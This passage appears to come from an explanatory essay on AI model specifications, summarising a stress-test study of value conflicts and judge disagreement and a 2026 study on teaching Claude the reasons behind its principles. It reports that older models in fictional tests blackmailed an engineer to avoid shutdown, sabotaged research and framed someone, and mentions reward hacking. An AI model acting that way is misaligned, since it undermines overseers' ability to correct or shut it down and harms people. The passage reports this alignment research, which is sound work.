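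*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases systematically. The researchers took pairs of values, such as following instructions and protecting a business, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. The researchers collected over 300,000 varied requests and put them to twelve models from four companies. The models differed substantially in which value they favoured on more than 70,000 of these requests.

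They then checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three language models judged each answer against the document by majority vote. All five answers passed on 76% of randomly chosen requests, but on only 18% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most. All five failed on 1.1% of the random requests and 5.1% of the high-disagreement ones.

When every answer fails, the written rules may be at fault. In some cases, helping would break a safety rule, while refusing would break the instruction to assume users have good intentions. In other cases, the rules had gaps. When asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm. Some then suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered nothing, but the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant.

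The three judges often read the document differently. Pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a homeschooling plan left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted it because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because it considered omitting established science inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not carelessness.

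Unlike a formula, a text has to be interpreted, and differences in interpretation add noise to r0. Suppose the document's gap between two answers is typically off by τ = 0.5, and the choice of reader adds an independent error of the same size. The variance doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so when opinion is evenly split, the document's gap carries as much weight as 8 comparisons instead of 16. Averaging three independent readings would raise this to 12, but it would not fix a contradiction in the text or a misreading that all three share.

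The stress tests can help a developer find where to trust the text less and collect comparisons, but they don't measure τ itself. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the failure rates are poor estimates of how often models fail in everyday conversations. Five models from one company can also all fail because they share a flaw in their training. And the judges compared answers with the document, not with what people want, so the tests could miss a rule that is clear and always followed but wrong.

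### Teaching principles and teaching cases

A developer who finds a bad answer can correct that case and similar ones, or try to teach the principle behind the correction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Older Claude models had sometimes misbehaved seriously in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

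| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

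Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included reasons. Examples in which the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice were less like the tests, but they worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text. They also led to the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the tests no longer detect a problem that remains.

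They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of them was about blackmail specifically. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

When a designer learns a correction δ, a good fit to many similar cases is weak evidence that the correction will fit different ones. Training on thousands of near-copies of one dilemma improves the estimate of δ for that dilemma but does little to improve it for others. The designer should therefore test the correction on situations that differ from those that prompted it, and keep some test cases out of training.

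The results are consistent with cases being useful, since the advice set was a collection of cases. Its quality depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They don't expect their methods to stop reward hacking when the training environment encourages it.

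In these experiments, the researchers assumed the constitution was correct and tested ways of teaching it to a model that did not follow it. They did not test what happens when people's choices reveal a mistake in the text. OpenAI compares its own document to a written constitution that needs case law, because nobody can foresee every situation. A ruling on one case can correct such a document, particularly if it includes a reason that applies to other cases.

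Because principles affect behaviour so widely, errors in them also do more harm. In another 2026 experiment, researchers at Anthropic taught models different written specifications and then trained them all on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed the values of its own specification in unrelated areas such as art and transport. The text each model had read beforehand shaped how it generalised from the examples. If that text contains a mistaken principle, training on good examples could spread the mistake to situations that nobody has checked.
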